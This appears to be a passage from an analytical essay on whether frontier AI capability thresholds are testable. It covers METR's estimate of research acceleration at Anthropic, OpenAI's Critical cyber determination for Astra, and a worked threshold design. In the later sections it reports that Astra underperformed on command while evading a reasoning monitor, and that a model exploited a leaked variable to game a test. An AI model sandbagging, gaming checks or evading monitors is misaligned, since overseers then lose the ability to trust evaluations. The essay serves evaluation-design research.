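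METR thought the newer internal models made a lasting change more likely than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but that means outsiders can criticise only the evidence METR relied on less.

The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The measured pace also depends on which tests an index includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and work by agents than Epoch's, and that progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. A company that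 works mainly on programming could double its pace on one index but not on the other.

### Why staff said twelve times

Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, the Indian Express reports. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both numbers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted by adding an emoji, and Brinsa writes that METR treated them as very loose evidence.

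Exaggeration probably explains some of the gap between 12 and 2, but not most of it. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. A more important reason is that staff were describing their own work, while METR was estimating how fast the company's models improved. Much of the time needed to build a model is spent waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. Suppose people's own work takes up 55% of that time, and AI makes it 12 times faster. The new total is 0.55/12 + 0.45 ≈ 0.50 of the old one, so the company would develop models twice as fast, and both figures could be correct.

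This example leaves out that AI also changes which work people do. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. An employee may count all the extra experiments as extra output, although most are presumably the less promising ones that people used to skip.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez mentions some supporting evidence, including that progress seems to have sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's own staff had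 no consensus on AI's share.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

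The company had also turned down a few requests for data. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and that this information was commercially sensitive.

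The first of these reasons is serious because publishing methods for speeding up research could increase the danger the threshold is meant to limit. It would apply equally to any other company that measured its own acceleration. The evidence for a threshold on the pace of research consists largely of trade secrets, so in practice only the company and a few invited evaluators will be able to judge whether the company has reached it.

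Those who saw the evidence seem to have found it persuasive. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the estimate of a doubling more seriously. Some outsiders also changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him. So people with different expectations moved towards a common view of the facts, though some had to take much of the evidence on trust.

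### Whether Anthropic had crossed its line

METR's November assessment did not focus on whether Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but readers quickly raised the question. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company already had. METR's conclusions match the policy's conditions fairly closely. It found that the pace of progress had about doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, so acceleration could well continue.

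A stricter reader could reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures. If the old rate is 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI has therefore sped up progress by a factor of 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7, which is less than the doubling the policy requires. The policy's baseline is also the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared the current rate with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would give a smaller factor.

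This does not show that Cotra was wrong. The policy requires only that automation plausibly explains "a substantial part" of the doubling, which suggests that Anthropic would accept some contribution from other causes. If the true acceleration was a factor of 3, which METR thought possible, the same calculation gives 3/1.4 ≈ 2.1, and Anthropic would meet even the stricter test. Cotra's reading seems more natural, but an evaluator could defend the other from the text.

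McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. The verdict came first, in a document for investors. Zinner traces how the company's statements changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original share prospectus | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
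| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until after it occurred |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based the final determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The determination concerned the company's direction, so it is consistent with Anthropic's position the day before, which concerned only Mythos 5.2. The policy's other ground for meeting the threshold is a model's ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. A company can thus meet a threshold for automated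 research while believing that none of its models could take over its research.

The wording allows a finding based on expectation with good reason, since a safeguard introduced only after test scores showed a faster trend would come too late. But such a finding is the hardest kind for outsiders to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the Mythos 5.2 card included only a plan to publish more soon about trends in acceleration.

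The determination does not require Anthropic to stop developing models. Its policy describes plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for threats from insiders (human or AI), carry out ambitious security research, and systematically assess the alignment of its models. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

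### Disagreements about facts and about wording

Giving everyone the unredacted report might resolve only one of the two kinds of disagreement. The hidden evidence could settle Ord's doubt about a single jump, and the next few models will provide more data in any case. But Anthropic and METR had the same private figures in August and still described 1.97 differently.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
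|---|---|---|
| Did progress speed up lastingly, or did Mythos produce one jump? | Fact | Scores for several more models |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Fact | Evidence of how fast research would go without it |
| Has open-ended research sped up as much as tasks that are easy to grade? | Fact | Measures of results from real research |
| Is an estimate of 1.97 below the line? | Wording | A rule for estimates whose margin of error includes the line |
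| Which earlier period is the baseline? | Wording | Named dates and models |
| When does an expectation count? | Wording | A time limit and a required level of confidence |

Some of the factual questions are easier to answer than others. Several more models could arrive within a year, but Anthropic can't easily find out how fast it would progress without AI. It could forbid some teams to use AI, but that would be very expensive and would probably meet the same resistance that METR met from developers. METR's 80% may remain a guess however much data Anthropic collects.

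The question about open-ended research is also partly about wording. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities in general, while METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other tasks. An evaluator who thinks benchmark scores fairly measure general progress will consider METR's evidence nearly sufficient, but one who wants to see faster progress on messy work will not. Rodriguez points out that the benchmarks could also understate progress, since mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even as models began to solve famous open problems.

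On the Anthropic evidence, OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement would be much easier to meet than its Critical threshold. High requires an effect on researchers comparable to giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer. Even if the staff's estimate of 12 were several times too high, an evaluator could reasonably think that AI was helping that much. METR's estimate of 2, and even its upper figure of 3, would be well below the fivefold pace in the lagging indicator for Critical. The same findings could therefore put a company over OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's only threshold, but far below the level at which OpenAI has promised to halt development.

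OpenAI's public claims about its own progress use different terms again. It says that it has an automated research intern, and The Indian Express quotes it as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. An intern ranks below a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI could still have reached High, because High concerns the total effect on a researcher, who can direct many copies of an intern at once. The 2028 target is more informative about Critical, because a company still working towards an automated researcher presumably does not think it has a superhuman one.

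The two companies have also published different kinds of evidence. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data on its internal use of AI as detailed as OpenAI's, so his criticism of METR's charts makes little use of Anthropic's data. OpenAI's records show how often agents finish research tasks of a given length without help, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how quickly the models are improving. The pace of progress can double even if agents rarely finish long tasks alone, because people can direct them and correct their mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, METR heard that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic mainly in this way, with a few signs that more autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

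## What makes a threshold testable

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, a level it had never assigned before. Unlike the thresholds for automated research, this one describes results that people can observe directly. A model meets it if it can do either of two things:

1. Find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
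2. Devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

A hardened system is one whose defenders have added strong protections. When a model attacks such a system in a laboratory, testers can see whether it gets through, and the software's maintainers can confirm that the flaw it used is real. Nobody has to decide whether the model works like a mid-career engineer. Even so, OpenAI took 25 days to get from suspicion to a determination, and the last step was a judgement.

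### How OpenAI reached its determination on Astra

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it had a few days of internal test results and some expert opinions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet classified the model.

Before it had the final answer, OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began to monitor the model whenever it used tools. On 18 August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

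Automated tests could not settle whether Astra had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests started from known flaws, but the threshold is about unknown ones. Astra did find and use two unknown flaws during the testing.

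The most convincing evidence came from experiments that closely matched the threshold's wording. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some common research tools. They supervised only for safety and to check the results, and could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also defeated the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

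In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class.

Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's on "hardened", but the two teams tested under different conditions. OpenAI's experts gave the model web access and let it direct up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. "Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also mean different things.

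The word "many" needed interpretation too. OpenAI's expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's successes included attacks on phones and cloud databases. OpenAI concluded from its investigation "all together" that Astra met the threshold, but did not specify how many systems would have been enough.

The determination looks sound, because Astra broke into several kinds of well-protected system with almost no help. Vague wording matters little when a model is well past the threshold on any reasonable interpretation, but it matters when a model is close to it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 challenges, as High. Evaluators cannot tell from the wording whether a model that solved 55 would be High or Critical.

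OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days after the determination. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### Published criteria for a good threshold

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, ask for three properties in a capability threshold:

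1. It is reasonably convenient to measure.
2. It corresponds closely to the threat, so there is a reason to think that a model at this level makes the harm more likely.
3. It is reasonably easy to resolve, meaning that experts who examine the results will agree on whether the model has exceeded it.

They consider agreement crucial, and want experts to argue while they are designing the threshold, before there is a result to argue about. They would accept a human comparison such as "high-school level" if an expert could tell what it meant for the ability in question.

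The paper's main example concerns software developers who might attack the critical infrastructure they work for. A possible threshold is the ability to write malicious code that spreads inside the network and very probably escapes standard security products. The reasoning is that code that basic products catch would do little harm. This connects the threshold to the danger well, although evaluators would still need a figure for "very probably".

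Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also want thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree. They recommend collecting more data if the confidence interval around a measurement includes the threshold. They also recommend a margin of safety, for example by setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, but the starting point for "halfway" is unclear. If experts score 60% on a test and novices score 20%, the threshold could be 30%, measured from zero, or 40%, measured from the novices' score.

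In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them". Some of the published cyber thresholds they compare already contain numbers. One of Magic's thresholds is crossed when a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic specified the person, the time and the budget, but not how large the chance must be. The researchers would go beyond capability tests and combine evidence about attackers, defences and models in a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of the events that lead to harm. This would make the argument about harm explicit, but experts would probably have to guess many of the probabilities.

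Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to measurable risk tiers and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, must fix them in advance. This prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance shortly before a release, though each company still decides how much risk it accepts. The code also calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out", which is a much more demanding standard than "measurable".

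Most frameworks fall well short of these criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for describing thresholds in words, at 50% each. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful.

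Companies cannot fix this just by copying one another. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds.

These scores show whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. OpenAI got credit for its threshold of a fivefold pace of progress, even though it does not define the "generational" improvement that evaluators would have to time. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might score some passages differently.

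### Seven features of a testable threshold

The published criteria leave out some things that have caused trouble in practice, such as the choice of success rate. The list below combines those criteria with lessons from actual tests, several of which come from Astra's system card.

1. An observable result. Evaluators need something they can check, such as a working attack or a finished task. OpenAI retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences, because another AI model judged the designs. A high score might have shown only that Astra could copy that model's mistakes.

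2. A named comparison group, if the threshold refers to people. On a set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, but OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 27% would be better than the average expert and still below the threshold.

3. A success rate. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 59% of its attempts on average. Whether it "can" carry out such attacks depends on which figure counts.

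4. Stated tools and elicitation, including how to score refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%. Many of its failures were refusals, and when OpenAI counted these as correct answers, the score rose to 90%.

5. A rule for uncertain results. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. That was reasonable, but a company should decide in advance how many of the four are enough and how large a margin of error it will accept.

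6. Room above current scores. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models had saturated them. Its tests for the Critical level in biology still have room. On one that asks models to predict how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, and the indicative threshold is 0.60.

7. An argued link to harm. OpenAI chose that figure of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting the level was difficult. The protein itself is not a threat. The test matters only if the skill it measures would also help someone design a dangerous biological agent, which OpenAI has to argue for separately.

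Whether a test has room above current scores and a link to harm affects how useful evaluators' agreement is in deciding when to add safeguards. It doesn't affect whether they agree, because people can agree perfectly about a saturated or irrelevant test.

### The features applied to published thresholds

The table applies the list to OpenAI's cyber threshold and to one threshold from each of the four kinds that involve minds, workers, hours or the pace of research.

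| Feature | Cyberattacks (OpenAI, Critical) | Instrumental reasoning (Google DeepMind, Level 1, superseded) | An engineer for every researcher (OpenAI, High) | Tasks of two to eight hours (Anthropic, version 2.2, superseded) | Twice the pace (Anthropic, version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable result | Yes, a working attack | Partly, through test tasks | Partly, through researchers' output | Yes, a finished task | Partly, through an index of test scores |
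| Comparison group | Not needed | None for awareness | Partly: "mid-career" | No: unclear whose hours | Partly: an earlier period without dates |
| Success rate | No: "many" systems | No | No | No | Not needed: the factor of two does this job |
| Tools and elicitation | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
| Rule for uncertain results | No | Yes, but without a level of confidence | No | Partly, through a general rule of caution | No |
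| Room above current scores | Yes | Yes, in 2025 | Some | No | Yes |
| Link to harm | Strong | Disputed | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

Every threshold in the table that describes what a model can do lacks a success rate. This is the easiest gap to fill, since a company only has to choose a number and justify it. A comparison group is much harder to add, because someone has to recruit people and pay them to do the tasks.

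Some gaps also matter more than others. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research has a precise number, but its gaps still left room for METR and Anthropic to disagree. The cyber threshold has gaps too, but Astra's successes were easy to recognise, and no one needed a human baseline to interpret them. A single missing feature can prevent agreement, so ranking the thresholds by their number of features would be a mistake.

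The test evidence for OpenAI's engineer threshold is also thin. In one test, models debug real research experiments whose faults took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), which OpenAI judged to be below its indicative threshold for High. With only 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. If the indicative threshold were 85%, this test alone could not show that Astra was below it.

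### Rewriting "human-level situational understanding"

If a company wants to strengthen its controls once a model has "human-level situational understanding", it could build a testable threshold from part of what that phrase suggests.

A test of a threshold based on human-level understanding first needs a fair comparison between people and models. People cannot take a test about being a language model, but a person and a model can both log in to the same unfamiliar computer account and work out what the account is allowed to do, what records exist of its activity, who can see them, and whether the system is a test copy or in live use. This comparison is fair because the correct answers do not depend on who has logged in.

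All the numbers in the following version are invented for illustration.

1. Result: the model works in 200 new computer environments and answers ten factual questions about each. It succeeds in an environment only if all ten answers match those the builders wrote down beforehand.
2. Comparison group: 40 systems engineers with at least five years' experience each try ten of the environments, which they have never seen. They succeed 70% of the time on average, and the company fixes the threshold at that figure.
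3. Conditions: people and models have the same permissions and tools, and up to four hours per environment. The model gets one attempt at each, with the best available scaffold and explicit permission to investigate.
4. Decision: the model has reached the threshold if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 70%. The company rules the threshold out if the whole interval is below 60%, which leaves ten points for better elicitation. In any other case, the result is inconclusive and the stronger controls apply.
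5. Renewal: the company builds harder environments and measures a new human score once any model exceeds 90%.

The engineers would need at most 40 × 10 × 4 = 1,600 hours. That is a lot of time but feasible, and less than the 2,529 hours of human work that METR used for its original time horizons.

The company also needs an argument about harm. It could argue that its existing controls are designed to stop a dishonest engineer with ordinary access. If a model understood its surroundings as well as such an engineer, it could find the weak points in those controls, and thousands of copies might be running at once. Above the threshold, the company would therefore need controls that work even if the model knows exactly how they operate.

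Three imagined models show how the decision rule works. If a model succeeds in a share p of the 200 environments, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

| Model | Successes | Score | 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 168 of 200 | 84% | 79% to 89% | Reached |
| B | 84 of 200 | 42% | 35% to 49% | Ruled out |
| C | 130 of 200 | 65% | 58% to 72% | Inconclusive, so the controls apply |

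Model A clearly passes, but evaluators would still need to check that it had not found the answers through a fault in the test. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, early versions of a model used the name of a variable the designers had left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers each question had. In a test of situational awareness, noticing such a clue might be the skill evaluators want to measure, so the designers would have to decide beforehand whether it counts.

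Model B clearly fails only if it was trying. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. If Model B had hidden 16 points in the same way, its real score would be 58%, with an interval of 51% to 65%, and the result would be inconclusive.

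The company could train a copy of Model B briefly on some separate environments and see whether its score jumped. If the training taught the copy something new, the company might overestimate Model B's ability, but that error would at least lead to more caution.

The company needs more evidence about Model C. Suppose it tests the model in 600 more environments and the overall score stays at 65%. The interval narrows to between 62% and 68%, so the model is now clearly below the engineers' average. But it is also above 60%, and better elicitation might still bring it to 70%. More tests of the same kind can't resolve this, because the ten-point margin allows for a weakness in the method, not chance. The company would need to try better tools and see how much they help.

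Competent evaluators could therefore agree that the evidence on Model C is inconclusive, and would also agree on what the company had to do in response. Evaluators could rarely agree on even that much under the published thresholds.

### What the rewritten threshold leaves out

The new threshold covers much less than the original phrase. It does not settle whether a model understands anything in Searle's sense, and it leaves out self-locating knowledge and the ability to recognise a test from the style of its questions. The company could test for the last two separately, without comparing the model with humans.

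Requiring ten correct answers also hides differences between models. A model that always finds the activity records but often misjudges its permissions could get the same score as one with the opposite weakness, even though the first might be far better at avoiding oversight.

Model B is below the threshold but could still be dangerous. It fully worked out its situation in 84 environments, and if a company ran it thousands of times a day, it might do so often enough to cause serious trouble. The 70% figure is based on what engineers can do, and danger may not begin at the same point. A company worried about repeated attempts might prefer a much lower figure, but it could then no longer call the threshold "human-level".

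### The case for keeping some judgement

Someone has to check whether a score means what it seems to mean, because no rule can list every possible problem in advance. A rule that counted any working attack on the browser would have accepted Astra's first success, but experts noticed that the copy it attacked lacked some protections. In another test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different flaw that was already public. A program that recorded only whether the attack worked would not have shown this.

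Judgement is also useful when a danger appears outside the tests. If employees saw a model disable its own monitoring in ordinary use, the company would be wrong to wait for a test score of 70% before acting.

The main argument against judgement is that companies can use it to excuse inconvenient results, as xAI did when it released a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

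A company could reduce this problem by making safeguards easier to add than to remove. Its experts could apply safeguards to a low-scoring model whenever they had a good reason. To remove safeguards from a high-scoring model, they would have to identify a specific fault in the test, publish their reasoning as far as security allowed, and have outside evaluators repeat the test with the fault corrected. Stelling and colleagues take a similar approach to their own subjective scores, publishing the passage and reasoning behind each one so that readers can disagree.

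The company can do much of the remaining judging before the test. It can decide whether to compare the model with average engineers or the best ones, and whether to allow five points or fifteen for better elicitation. These choices can't be settled by measurement, and experts will probably disagree about them, but if the company has to choose before it sees a score, it cannot pick whichever answer lets it release the model.
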